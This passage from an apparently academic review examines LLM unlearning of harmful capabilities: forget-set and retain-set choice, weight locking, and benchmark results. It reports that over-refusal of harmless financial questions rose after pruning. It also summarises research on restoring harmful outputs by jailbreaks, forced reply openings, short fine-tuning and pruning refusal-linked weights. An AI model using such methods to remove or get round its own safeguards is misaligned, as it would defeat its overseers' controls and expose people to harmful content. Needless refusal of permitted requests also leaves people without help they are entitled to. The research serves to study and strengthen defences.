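The closest independent support comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They set some of the model's weights to zero instead of training it. They used a signed version of the SNIP score to find the weights that helped the model write harmful answers, and excluded any that also mattered for Alpaca. The weights they zeroed made up 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model.

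To test for spread, the researchers selected weights using one kind of harm and measured another, after removing requests that belonged to both. For example, when they measured privacy harms, they excluded malware that steals personal data from the malware examples. This separates the selection and test data more strictly than a random split. Deleting weights chosen from malware answers still greatly reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Deleting the same number of random weights of similar size made no difference.

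The knowledge mostly survived. When the researchers forced the opening of its reply to get past refusals, the pruned Llama could still explain why requests were harmful, and its explanations scored 4.2 out of 5, compared with 4.6 before pruning. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored its harmful answers, although some looked like instructions but contained nothing usable. A long prompt with 16 invented exchanges, in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, also brought the pruned Llama's harmfulness score back to about that of the original.

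Orgad and colleagues therefore conclude that models use the same mechanism to produce different kinds of harmful answers, and that this mechanism is separate from the knowledge those answers draw on. They also found a side effect like the one on XSTest. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about financial advice rose from 2.3% to 70.1%, while the Qwen models often began with an apology but rarely refused.

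This shared mechanism depends on earlier safety training, so it can't fully explain the ripple effect. The researchers disabled refusals in several models, forced a harmful opening, and limited pruning so that accuracy on trivia questions fell by at most five percentage points. Within that limit, pruning reduced harmfulness by 82% in Llama but only 12% in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which had no explicit safety training. Zhang and colleagues found a strong ripple effect in the same version of Mistral, but they did not disable refusals before attacking. Newly learned refusals may therefore account for more of the effect on Mistral than on Llama.

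Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, offer a definition that helps here. Let $D$ be the training data, $A$ the training procedure, $S$ the forget set, and $S^{\text{full}}$ every example in $D$ of the behaviour that $S$ illustrates. They use "untraining" for approximating $A(D \setminus S)$, a model trained without the listed examples. Unlearning, in their sense, has to generalise:

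$$U(A(D), S, D) \approx A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}}).$$

Triantafillou and colleagues interpret the ripple effect as unlearning the ability to respond in a harmful manner. On that reading, the ideal result is a model whose training data included chemistry textbooks but no harmful answers. Such a model would have had no harmful replies to imitate, but it would retain most of the facts behind them.

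Forgetting of facts spreads much less. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, took 584 topics from the biology questions in WMDP, found Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from each, and generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions about them. For a topic $c$, they define the ripple effect at distance $x$ as the average loss of accuracy on concepts $c'$ that far away:

$$R_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c,c')=x}\left[\,U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c')\,\right],$$

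where $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta'$ the unlearned one, and $U$ here means accuracy. For all eight unlearning methods they tested on Llama 3, accuracy fell most near the target and generally recovered with distance. But even the nearest neighbours lost much less than the WMDP questions themselves, a difference that Rinberg and colleagues call the "bomb-next-door" gap. They suspect that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concepts mostly alone.

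Some of the gap could arise because a language model wrote the neighbouring questions from Wikipedia articles, so they may cover better-known facts than WMDP does. Still, the eight methods included RMU and circuit breakers, whose effects spread widely in the HarmBench experiment. Both results make sense if those methods mainly spread a reluctance to give harmful answers, which multiple-choice questions about biology don't measure.

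Even when unlearning spreads to new harmful questions, it doesn't always extend to new jailbreaks. As a baseline for their own method in *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained four small models with gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful examples while also teaching them to answer medical questions. Plain harmful questions from other collections then succeeded 0% of the time, but the same questions with unfamiliar jailbreak prompts succeeded 21% to 42%.

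In three of the four models, those rates were higher than before any training. The medical data was probably responsible, because training on it alone gave rates of 39% to 60%. Compared with training on the medical data alone, unlearning roughly halved the success of jailbreaks in three models but barely changed it in OLMo-2-7B. Zhang and colleagues found much larger reductions. The studies differ in their objectives, models and retain data, and Sasaki and colleagues did not isolate the cause. But if a model relies on recognising harmful requests, one would expect forgetting to work on new questions and fail when someone disguises them.

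Two other papers are consistent with this. *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, 2025) reports that certain tokens in ordinary users' prompts can trigger an unlearned model's forgetting behaviour. *JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues) found that jailbreaks against unlearned models mainly activate middle-layer weights that unlearning had not erased.

### Harms that resist unlearning

Many of PAIR's successes against the unlearned models were on open-ended requests, such as one for a post arguing that disabled people are a burden on the economy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to dispersed knowledge, which also makes it hard to unlearn how to write articles that lie about a genocide's death toll. Two such articles made different arguments, while two answers about pipe bombs listed much the same materials and steps. Persuasive writing is also hard to remove because a model uses the same skill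 to argue for true claims.

To look for other limits, Zhang and colleagues took 15 questions from each of the 16 risk categories in AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and policy documents. They ran the searched-suffix attack with these 240 questions on Llama after Safe Unlearning on HarmBench.

Many of the failures involved implicit harms. In one example, a user asks the model to sort people's profiles by nationality, and the result may be biased. The model only needs to know how to sort a list, so there is no harmful procedure for unlearning to remove. Most of the failures in the discrimination, child harm and hate speech categories were of this kind.

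In other cases, the harm depended on context or policy. Building a chemical sprayer could be harmless or dangerous, and a dating script for young adults could be acceptable under one company's rules and forbidden under another's. According to Zhang and colleagues, this group includes many of the failures on privacy, sexual content, violence and operational misuse.

The category rates are very uncertain, since three successes out of 15, for example, would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 48%. The examples are more informative than the ranking of categories, and they suggest that some of the remaining harmful capability depends on how people define harm. A farmer and a poisoner could both ask for the same sprayer design, and a scorer that counts the design as harmful will record a successful attack in either case.

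## What should the forget set contain?

A developer who decides that the sprayer design is harmful still has to choose the text used to make a model forget it. That text could be a poisoner's instructions, a plain account of how sprayers work, papers on toxic aerosols, or a chapter written for the purpose by a language model, and each covers different material.

| Forget set | Typical entry | What it covers | What it tends to miss |
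|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question-answer pairs | A request to break into a car, with the steps | The listed requests and close relatives | Unlisted requests, and other ways to answer the listed ones |
| General answers on the same subjects | An explanation of how car locks work | The knowledge behind the harmful answer | The habit of complying with harmful requests |
| Expert text on a hazardous field | A research paper on drug-resistant bacteria | The technical background of one field | Everyday crime, abuse and persuasion |
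| Synthetic text | A textbook sentence that a model wrote about biosecurity | Whatever the writing model knows and is willing to write | Details it doesn't know or leaves out |

Researchers who train on question-answer pairs mostly test with jailbreaks, while those who train on expert or synthetic text mostly test with multiple-choice questions. Their results are therefore hard to compare directly.

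### Eraser and its borrowed answers

Constrained Knowledge Unlearning built its forget set the way Eraser, a 2024 method by Lu and colleagues, did, by pairing AdvBench requests with answers from another model. Lu and colleagues used a public uncensored model with 30 billion parameters. They didn't have human testers coax answers out of Llama 2 itself because that takes a lot of work, and because they expected forgetting one answer to weaken other answers to the same question.

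The training code changed the random text around each request in every epoch. The full objective is

$$L = \max(0,\ \gamma + L_f) + L_h + L_r.$$

The first term, $L_f$, is the capped gradient ascent that Constrained Knowledge Unlearning later reused, with $\gamma$ as the threshold. The other two terms penalise any change from the original model's predictions on two sets of harmless replies. $L_r$ covers the refusals that Llama 2 gave to the plain harmful requests. $L_h$ covers questions about the things named in the harmful answers. For each thing, the code picked one of ten question templates, such as what it is used for or where to find it, and the original model supplied the reply to preserve. When $L_f$ reaches the threshold, training continues on $L_h$ and $L_r$, which gives the model time to recover.

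The table shows attack success rates on Llama 2 with $\gamma$ set to 2. GPT-3.5 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a rating above 2 counted as a success. In the persuasion attack, GPT-4o-mini rewrote each request in five persuasive ways, and only the most harmful reply counted.

| Attack | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, after | AdvExtent, before | AdvExtent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
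| Role-play prompt | 19.61% | 0.57% | 23.74% | 0.47% |
| Evolved prompts | 24.61% | 2.88% | 44.36% | 5.99% |
| Searched suffix | 40.57% | 8.26% | 17.74% | 1.67% |
| Persuasion | 67.30% | 8.84% | 76.97% | 8.15% |

Average accuracy on seven general tests hardly changed, from 63.59 to 63.76. Eraser refused 8.66% of 150 harmless questions about harmful topics, such as what the legal risks of a crime are, compared with 8.00% for the original model and 48.99% after refusal fine-tuning.

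Some of this protection comes from the refusals. When Lu and colleagues left out $L_r$ but kept the same forget set and threshold, the role-play prompt succeeded on about 15 of the 520 requests instead of 3.

The abstract of the Eraser paper also says that the method can benefit from unlearning "general answers related to harmful queries". Lu and colleagues seem to mean that the answers can come from another model. They ran no experiment with harmless background text, so the paper doesn't show whether unlearning such text helps. They found that training on another model's answers worked, but they didn't compare those answers with Llama 2's own.

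### What happens if the forget set is random

We learn more about the choice of text from the runs in which Lu and colleagues replaced the harmful answers with random tokens. The table compares these with matching runs that kept the harmful answers. "Repair terms" are $L_h$ and $L_r$.

| Text to forget | Repair terms | Role-play success | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 19.61% | 63.59 |
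| Harmful answers | No | 0.00% | 62.24 |
| Random tokens | No | 5.38% | 61.65 |
| Harmful answers | Yes | 0.57% | 63.76 |
| Random tokens | Yes | 19.03% | 63.61 |

Without the repair terms, unlearning random strings lowered the success rate almost three quarters as much as unlearning harmful answers did, so a model with a success rate of 5% may have forgotten nothing about bombs or poisons. The accuracy scores are little help in detecting this, because a loss of two points looks tolerable.

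With the repair terms, unlearning on random strings did almost nothing, while unlearning on harmful answers still worked. So the content of the forget set matters. But the random strings also differ from the harmful answers in not being language, so harmless answers on the same subjects would have been a better control. The test also used only one model and the weakest of the four attacks. Still, the control takes little extra work. Anyone who reports a low attack success rate after unlearning could repeat the run on random text with the same repair terms, and attribute only the difference to the harmful text.

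*Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the damage may come from including facts the model never learned in the forget set. The researchers taught a model some facts about each of TOFU's fictional authors and withheld others. They then ran gradient ascent on a forget set of known facts, and separately on a larger set that also included withheld facts. After 60 steps, the larger set had made the model only slightly better at forgetting, with the probability of the answers it was supposed to forget at 0.292, compared with 0.312 for the smaller set. But the probability of correct answers about other authors, which the model was supposed to keep, was 0.412 with the larger set and 0.658 with the smaller one.

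One step of gradient ascent on a forget set $F$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the loss on any other data $D$ by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(D) \approx \eta\,\langle g_F,\ g_D\rangle,$$

where $g_F$ and $g_D$ are the gradients of the loss on the two sets. If the inner product is near zero, $D$ is safe. Kim and colleagues found that the gradients of known facts overlapped little with those of other authors' facts, while the gradients of unknown facts overlapped a lot. There was no particular memory to attack, so the update hit general abilities. Random strings would be an extreme case. An uncensored 30-billion-parameter model may also write details that a 7-billion-parameter Llama never knew, in which case part of a borrowed forget set does only harm.

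### Ten times as much variety

The model can write its own harmful answers, which avoids borrowing them. Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, with a defence called Layer-AdvPatcher. They look for the layers that most favour words such as "sure" after a harmful request, and fine-tune the worst one to comply. Then they delete a random tenth of the tokens in each request, collect the model's harmful replies, and train the same layer and its neighbours to unlearn them.

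Ouyang and colleagues compared three forget sets: 80% of AdvBench, an augmented version written by the fine-tuned model, and a version ten times larger in which other toxic wording replaced the usual words of agreement. Compared with the ordinary augmented set, the large set gave a lower attack success rate at layer 27 but did worse at layer 28. They suggest that the extra variety added noise or led to overfitting, but they didn't test either explanation.

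This is weak evidence against variety, because the large set varied how a reply agrees to help rather than what it helps with, and its size also changed. The paper's success rates are also hard to interpret. On Mistral, the full defence raised the success rate of suffixes found by search from 41% to 59% and that of PAIR from 63% to 75%, while the average harmfulness rating fell under both attacks. If the two measures can move in opposite directions, an ablation that reports only one of them provides limited evidence.

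### Expert text: the WMDP corpora

WMDP's developers built their forget sets from documents instead of answers. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers began with a threat model, chose the subfields and kinds of knowledge that mattered for it, and then selected relevant documents from good databases. Expert curation of this kind can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The resulting sets are very uneven in size, with about 24,500 pieces of text on biosecurity and 1,000 on cybersecurity.

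The corpora have no section on chemistry, although the benchmark includes chemistry questions. They also omit any subfield missing from the threat model and nearly everything in AdvBench, from car theft to harassment. They consist of expository text, so they include no examples of a chat model agreeing to a harmful request.

Much of the text isn't harmful by itself either. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quotes two passages from the biosecurity corpus, one about penicillin-resistant bacteria in urine cultures and the other about viruses that carry vaccine antigens. A doctor would want a model to know both. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, training Llama 3 with circuit breakers on this corpus lowered its accuracy in college medicine from 63% to 43%.

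Researchers don't use most of the corpus anyway. The original RMU experiments, as Pal and colleagues point out, took only the first 600 articles.

### A random twentieth does as well as the whole

Pal and colleagues tested how small a forget set could be. They drew random subsets and unlearned Zephyr on each. The table shows the model's accuracy on WMDP questions after unlearning; random guessing would score 25%. The figures for the 5% subsets are averages over five random draws.

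| Method and subject | Before unlearning | Full forget set | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biosecurity | 64.7% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| NPO, biosecurity | 64.7% | 25.9% | 27.5% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 44.5% | 26.4% | 26.7% |
| NPO, cybersecurity | 44.5% | 31.8% | 32.8% |

Unlearning with the full set and with the subsets reduced general knowledge about equally. Choosing the subset by gradient size, by position among the other texts or by how well the model had memorised each text was not reliably better than choosing it at random. Pal and colleagues call this the coreset effect, after the term for a small sample that can stand in for a whole dataset.

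The small subsets need more passes. RMU normally makes one pass through the data, but with 1% of the texts it took more than 70 to reach the same accuracy. Seventy passes through 1% of the data equal 0.7 of a full pass, so the number of updates was of the same order as before, even though RMU used far fewer distinct texts.

Pal and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 pick out the keywords in each subset, then unlearned on those keywords alone for 300 epochs. This achieved most of the effect, and the model again wrote nonsense when continuing a passage from the corpus.

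They attribute the result to redundancy, since the texts in the forget set are so similar that a few can represent the rest. That is plausible, but RMU's reliance on recognising hazardous text suggests a more specific explanation, which is that thirty articles full of words like "pathogen" may be enough for learning to recognise a field, even if they mention very few of its facts. If so, the coreset effect is further evidence that the knowledge is still there, because training on a twentieth of several thousand papers could not remove the contents of them all.

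Small forget sets did not make the models easier to jailbreak. A strengthened version of the suffix attack brought RMU's biosecurity accuracy back up to 52% after unlearning on the full set and 49% after unlearning on 5% of it, against an original 65%. The size of the forget set did matter in some cases when the models were later fine-tuned. When Pal and colleagues trained NPO models on unrelated school mathematics, the hazardous answers returned faster and more fully in those unlearned on small subsets. A larger forget set may therefore make unlearning somewhat more durable, which the usual test doesn't measure.

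### Textbooks written to order

If the exact texts matter so little, a developer might not need experts to collect them. Zhu and colleagues tried to build a forget set from only the name of a field. GPT-4o-mini listed ten subfields, then wrote 20 bullet points per subfield for each of four audiences, from primary school pupils to doctoral students. It turned each of the 800 points into five short textbook chapters. The researchers used the 20,000 longest sentences as the forget set.

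They compared it with the expert corpora and two simpler substitutes. One was a list of key facts that GPT-4o-mini wrote when given only a keyword. The other consisted of passages that the same model had picked out of large collections of web text. Their score balances forgetting against damage:

$$\mathcal{U} = -0.5\,S_f + 0.5\,S_r,$$

where $S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on the forgotten subject and $S_r$ the average percentage change on general tests. When RMU lowered Mistral's biosecurity accuracy from 67.5% to 30.9%, a fall of 54%, and general ability fell by 5.2%, the score was 24.5. The next table averages the scores over two models and three unlearning methods. For Harry Potter, the "expert" set is the text of the novels.

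| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert or original text | 22.4 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| Synthetic textbook | 17.8 | 17.3 | 28.1 |
| Filtered web text | 14.5 | 7.4 | – |
| Keyword list | 8.7 | 14.1 | – |

Zhu and colleagues describe the textbooks as comparable to expert data. That is fair for cybersecurity, although the textbook's higher average comes from one run in which the expert corpus ruined Mistral's arithmetic. It is generous for biosecurity, where the expert corpus did better in five of the six combinations. The most surprising result is that sentences about the Harry Potter books worked better than the books themselves, perhaps because most of a novel is ordinary narration that a model needs for other purposes.

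A poor forget set can badly damage abilities that unlearning is meant to preserve. Zhu and colleagues also tested an existing cybersecurity set scraped from the website CTFTime. When they applied RMU to Mistral with this set, the model's score in school mathematics fell from 50% to under 5%.

An ablation tested whether diversity explained the textbooks' success by removing the steps of the recipe one after another. Each removal made the sentences more alike. The unlearning score fell from 17.8 to between 12.7 and 14.2 for biosecurity, and from 28.1 to 21.7 for Harry Potter, but stayed between 16.9 and 17.8 for cybersecurity. So variety helped with two of the three subjects, though the most repetitive biosecurity set did not have the lowest score.

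The size of the forget set can hardly have mattered in the RMU runs. Each run took at most 100 steps, with four texts per step, so none used more than 400 of the 20,000 sentences.

### Facts that the forget set omits

These experiments all test whether a model has lost knowledge of a whole field. The results differ when the aim is to remove particular facts. Besides adding unknown facts to the forget set, Kim and colleagues left known ones out. They unlearned five facts about each invented author and checked five others that the model also knew. The probability of the answers fell from 0.995 to 0.312 for the unlearned facts, but only to 0.624 for the omitted ones, hardly lower than the 0.658 for authors who weren't in the forget set. Forgetting hardly spread to other facts about the same author, in contrast to the ripple effect among harmful answers.

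*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) reports a similar result for facts about a chosen person or thing. In its main experiments, the forget set had to cover at least about 90% of what the model knows about the target. Unlearning became weaker as this requirement was relaxed, while knowledge of neighbouring subjects stayed fairly stable.

The choice of facts also matters, because a model that has lost a fact may still be able to work it out from others. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore adds the supporting facts to the forget set. To check that the benefit doesn't come from the extra examples, it compares forget sets with and without supporting facts, each containing 236 examples, after training Qwen3.5-27B on each for five epochs. The set with supporting facts scored higher for forgetting under all five unlearning methods, by 0.033 to 0.167 on a scale where most scores were near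 0.9, but the score for nearby knowledge fell each time. With gradient ascent, for instance, the forgetting score rose from 0.871 to 0.926, while the score for nearby knowledge fell from 0.857 to 0.745.

Dangerous procedures probably fall between these cases. The steps of two bomb recipes overlap far more than an invented novelist's birthplace and favourite genre do. But a rare technique that appears in none of the listed answers might survive unlearning as easily as an omitted birthplace.

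### Auditing the forget set

A developer has to find such gaps before fixing them, and the usual tests are too small to find them. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the forget set the test questions cover in MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning news articles and the Harry Potter books. A program converted the text into facts of the form "Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts", and a fact counted as covered if a test question named both its subject and its object. By this lenient measure, the questions covered 193 of 24,763 facts in the news articles (0.78%) and 2,922 of 41,123 in the books (7.11%).

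They then wrote roughly four questions for every fact and tested the unlearned models again. On MUSE's own news questions, gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model had cut the number of exactly recalled answers from 33 to 18. On the larger set, it cut them by only 21%, from 4,688 to 3,702.

About a third of the facts in each forget set also appeared in the retain set. Training then pushes the model both to forget and to keep the same fact, and if the model keeps it, a test of forgetting counts that as a failure. Jiang and colleagues write that this overlap makes unlearning look more effective than it is, but their figures indicate the opposite. The same model recalled the answer to 10.5% of the questions with the shared facts included and 5.3% without them.

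The counts are approximate, because only 76% of the facts extracted from the news and 61% of those from the books were accurate in a hand check. The problem is likely to be worse for harmful knowledge. Eraser's forget set mentions potassium nitrate in bomb recipes, and its repair set includes questions about what potassium nitrate is for. If an attacker later gets the model to describe the compound as an oxidiser, the model could have failed to forget the harmful material, or it could have retained the general knowledge it was meant to keep.

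### Does breadth, size or harmfulness do the work?

*From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the rival forget sets directly. It also introduces BiForget, a forget set written by the target model. The model lists points within the field and answers questions about them, and jailbreak prompts then draw out more. This should avoid the damage from including facts the model never learned. The table shows Llama 3's accuracy after RMU. Before unlearning, the model scored 71.1% on biosecurity and 47.2% on cybersecurity. A higher diversity score means more varied text.

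| Forget set | Bio: pieces of text | Bio: diversity | Bio: accuracy | Cyber: pieces of text | Cyber: diversity | Cyber: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 24,453 | 0.14 | 28.4% | 1,000 | 0.17 | 26.3% |
| Textbook | 20,505 | 0.15 | 33.0% | 20,893 | 0.16 | 27.2% |
| Keyword list | 20,000 | 0.18 | 70.4% | 20,000 | 0.20 | 38.2% |
| Filtered web text | 26,105 | 0.34 | 55.8% | 92,737 | 0.27 | 46.9% |
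| BiForget | 9,196 | 0.36 | 26.5% | 9,403 | 0.32 | 28.6% |

The size of the forget set clearly isn't what matters. The largest cybersecurity set has over 90 times as many pieces as the smallest and had almost no effect. Size also didn't determine the results with harmful question-answer pairs. Zhang and colleagues got strong protection from 100 questions, while Sasaki and colleagues got much weaker protection against jailbreaks from 40,000 examples.

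Diversity doesn't predict the results either. The expert biosecurity corpus is the least varied of its group but came second, and filtered web text is varied but worked poorly. Xu and colleagues also measured how close each set was to its field's name in a two-dimensional map of the texts. By that measure the expert biosecurity corpus was the least relevant of the five, so the measure is probably too crude to be useful.

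The training settings may matter as much as the data. Zhu and colleagues also used RMU to unlearn the textbook biosecurity set from Llama 3, but accuracy fell only to 49.2%, compared with 33.0% in the table. Xu and colleagues seem to have applied unlearning more strongly, since general knowledge scores dropped to 45% in their runs but stayed at about 60% in Zhu and colleagues' runs. These gaps between laboratories are larger than many of the differences between forget sets.

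Breadth seems to matter when facts are independent, as with the invented authors, and much less when the model only has to recognise a field. Whether the forget set needs harmful text is harder to judge. The biosecurity experiments show that unlearning ordinary scientific prose is enough to lower multiple-choice scores, but not that it would stop a chat model from complying with a harmful request. The ripple effect suggests that suppressing harmful answers depends partly on how such answers are written. A direct test would keep the AdvBench requests, the number of entries and the stopping threshold fixed, and pair each request either with its harmful answer or with a harmless explanation of the same materials. If the harmless explanations lowered the success of jailbreaks just as much, the protection would come from losing the subject matter, and the model would probably have lost harmless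 knowledge too, such as facts about fertiliser.

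## What data should mark the knowledge to keep?

Facts about fertiliser are more likely to survive unlearning if the developer marks them as knowledge to keep. Constrained Knowledge Unlearning uses Alpaca as its identification dataset and locks the 80% of weights in each MLP layer that matter most for Alpaca's answers. Li and colleagues suggest that a better dataset would cover more knowledge and put less emphasis on harmful content. These two changes affect different weights and may work against each other, though Li and colleagues present them as a single improvement.

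### A few harmful examples can change the ranking

The method scores a weight on each example and takes the average. If a share $h$ of the examples is harmful, the result is

$$I = (1-h)\,I_{\text{harmless}} + h\,I_{\text{harmful}}.$$

Suppose that weight A scores 0.01 on harmless examples and 0.60 on harmful ones, while weight B scores 0.03 and 0.

| Identification dataset | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked higher |
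|---|---|---|---|
| 5% harmful examples | 0.0395 | 0.0285 | A |
| No harmful examples | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | B |

Weight B matters three times as much as weight A for ordinary answers, but A still ranks higher once harmful examples make up more than about 3.2% of the data. This is the strongest argument for cleaner data, because a few harmful examples can protect a weight that hardly matters for anything else.

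When the sample is small, the order also depends on chance. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used the same scoring formula a year before Constrained Knowledge Unlearning, with 128 examples. If 5% of the full dataset were harmful, about 23% of samples of that size would contain four or fewer harmful examples, and B would rank higher in those samples.

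### Only weights near the cut-off change status

Reversing the order of A and B changes which weights are locked only if the cut-off falls between them. Suppose a layer has five weights and the method locks the four with the highest scores. If the other three all score above 0.05, the free weight is B with the mixed data and A with the clean data. But if one of the others scores 0.002 on both datasets, that weight is free either way, and A and B stay locked.

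Locking 80% of the weights puts the cut-off near the bottom of the ranking. With clean data, weight A becomes free only if about four fifths of the weights in its layer score above 0.01. The number of free weights stays the same, so each time cleaner data unlocks one weight, it locks another.

Replacing even 0.1% of the free weights could still matter. Four layers of Llama 2 have about 108 million free weights, so 0.1% is 108,000, and Orgad and colleagues greatly reduced harmful answers by deleting fewer weights than that. The effect of cleaner data therefore depends on which weights cross the cut-off, not only on how many.

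### What Alpaca's harmful requests would protect

Alpaca has about 52,000 instructions, with answers written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Wei and colleagues started from a cleaned version and removed safety-related pairs by searching for sensitive phrases. This left 45,874 pairs, so cleaning and filtering together removed at most about 12% of the original. Sensitive phrases also occur in harmless text, so the share of harmful requests is probably well below 12%. Orgad and colleagues also filtered Alpaca. If Li and colleagues used a filtered version, it would have little harmful content left to remove.

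If the full collection was used, many of its harmful requests are probably paired with refusals or warnings, because OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 to avoid harmful instructions. A high score on such a pair shows that a weight matters for the refusal or warning, not that it helps the model describe a dangerous procedure.

In that case, removing the harmful requests would mostly take protection away from refusals. Wei and colleagues showed that some weights do support refusals without mattering much for ordinary answers. They collected refusals from Llama-2-7B-Chat to 420 AdvBench requests, scored the weights on them, and set aside any weight that also ranked high on the filtered Alpaca data:

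$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{safety}}(q) - S^{\text{utility}}(p).$$

Here $S^{\text{safety}}(q)$ is the top $q$ percent of weights for refusals and $S^{\text{utility}}(p)$ is the top $p$ percent for Alpaca. Deleting fewer than 3% of the model's weights, chosen in this way, brought attack success close to 100% on the other AdvBench requests, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%. Deleting the top weights for refusals without first excluding the top weights for Alpaca lowered accuracy from 58% to about 35%. Many weights that matter for refusals evidently matter for ordinary tasks too, and a clean dataset would still lock those. The more specialised refusal weights are at risk because they matter little for ordinary text and so would not be locked.

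Unlocking them wouldn't necessarily weaken refusals. Gradient ascent may suppress harmful answers most easily by making refusals more probable. A cleaner dataset could then lower the attack success rate without changing the harmful knowledge.

The scoring formula ignores whether a weight makes a reply more or less likely. A weight that makes a compliant reply more likely would also score high on a refusal, since deleting it would change the refusal's probability. Harmful requests paired with refusals could therefore lock weights that support compliance, and removing those requests would free the weights for unlearning. Orgad and colleagues kept the sign of the score to tell the two kinds of weight apart. Without the sign, it is hard to predict whether removing Alpaca's refusals would help.

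One result favours keeping refusals in the identification dataset. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights that mattered least for refusals, Llama-2-7B-Chat became slightly more resistant to attacks that vary the decoding settings. If the dataset contained refusals, the weights left free for unlearning would include more of those that matter little for refusals, and these may be good weights to change. In the 13-billion-parameter model, though, the effect depended on how they scored the weights.

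### Locked weights don't guarantee unchanged behaviour

Both the proposal and the explanation behind it depend on a model keeping whatever its locked weights support. Wei and colleagues tested a similar assumption in Llama 2, which can stop refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on a few harmless Alpaca examples. They froze the weights that mattered most for refusals and fine-tuned the rest. The table shows how often the model then answered plain harmful requests.

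| Share of weights frozen | 10 Alpaca examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two thirds of the weights helped against fine-tuning on ten examples but hardly at all against fine-tuning on a hundred. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights.

If training can undo refusals without changing the weights that matter most for them, gradient ascent may be able to suppress harmful answers in the same way. The attacks that still succeed against Constrained Knowledge Unlearning would then need another explanation, such as early stopping. The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning on Alpaca only has to change a decision to refuse, and removing a procedure from locked weights could be much harder. But the suppression found in most unlearned models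 also changes what the model says, and it can happen without changing the weights that store the facts.

### Broader coverage protects facts with two uses

A wider identification dataset would include more chemistry, biology and computing, the subjects that harmful answers draw on. Even with every harmful example removed, a harmless chemistry lesson would be enough to lock the weights that harmless and harmful answers share.

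Orgad and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much the two kinds of answer share weights. In Qwen2.5-14B, the weights selected for one kind of harmful answer overlapped substantially with those for another, but hardly at all with those for trivia questions from TriviaQA. As a control, they tried to isolate factual knowledge with the same method, but couldn't separate it from the model's other abilities.

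These results suggest that the two changes Li and colleagues propose would have different effects. Reducing the harmful content in the retain data might let unlearning alter the specialised weights that an aligned model uses to produce harmful answers. Widening the data's coverage would still protect the facts in those answers from unlearning. A developer who wants the model to stop writing harmful replies might find this acceptable, and even useful, but it would not remove the knowledge.

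Even with a clean dataset, those specialised weights might stay locked. Wei and colleagues got their best results when they set aside roughly the 5% of weights most important for ordinary answers, whereas Constrained Knowledge Unlearning locks the top 80%. A weight can easily fall outside the top 5% but inside the top 80%, so the weights that support harmful answers could be separable in Wei and colleagues' experiments and still be locked by Constrained Knowledge Unlearning.

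Zhao, Ke and Huang (2025), in *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons*, ranked whole neurons in the MLP blocks by each neuron's activation multiplied by the length of the vector it adds to the hidden state. They selected the neurons that ranked highest for harmful requests, then excluded those that also ranked high for ordinary ones. Without this exclusion, changing the selected neurons badly damaged the model's general ability.

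Zhao and colleagues then trained the remaining neurons, and the weights that activate them, on refusals. In Vicuna, this cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack that uses another model, from 66% to 5%. Training less than 0.1% of the neurons was enough to improve safety, but the benefit shrank when both rankings included a much larger share of neurons. They suggest that the rankings overlapped more as they grew, so removing the shared neurons also removed more of the ones they wanted to train. Locking 80% of the weights could have the same effect on a larger scale.

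They only suggest the overlap as an explanation, and the neurons they found concern whether the model refuses. They identified these neurons using harmful requests without any harmful answers, so the experiment doesn't show where the model stores the knowledge those answers would contain.

### One dataset or two?

Wei et al., Orgad et al. and Zhao et al. each use two datasets, one for the behaviour they want to find and one for the abilities they want to preserve. Constrained Knowledge Unlearning uses only the second kind, so it can identify weights that matter little for Alpaca but cannot distinguish those that matter for harmful answers from those that matter for nothing.

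Weight A from the example matters 60 times as much for harmful examples as for harmless ones. Two scores would show this difference, but with only the clean score of 0.01, the method may well lock the weight. This is a reason to give harmful answers more attention when choosing which weights to lock, as long as they stay in a separate dataset and count towards freeing a weight. The forget set already contains these answers.

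Scoring each weight on both sets wouldn't solve the problem of facts that have both harmless and harmful uses. If a weight scored high on both, developers would still have to either lose some chemistry or keep some of what a bomb-maker needs.

### How much does the choice of examples matter?

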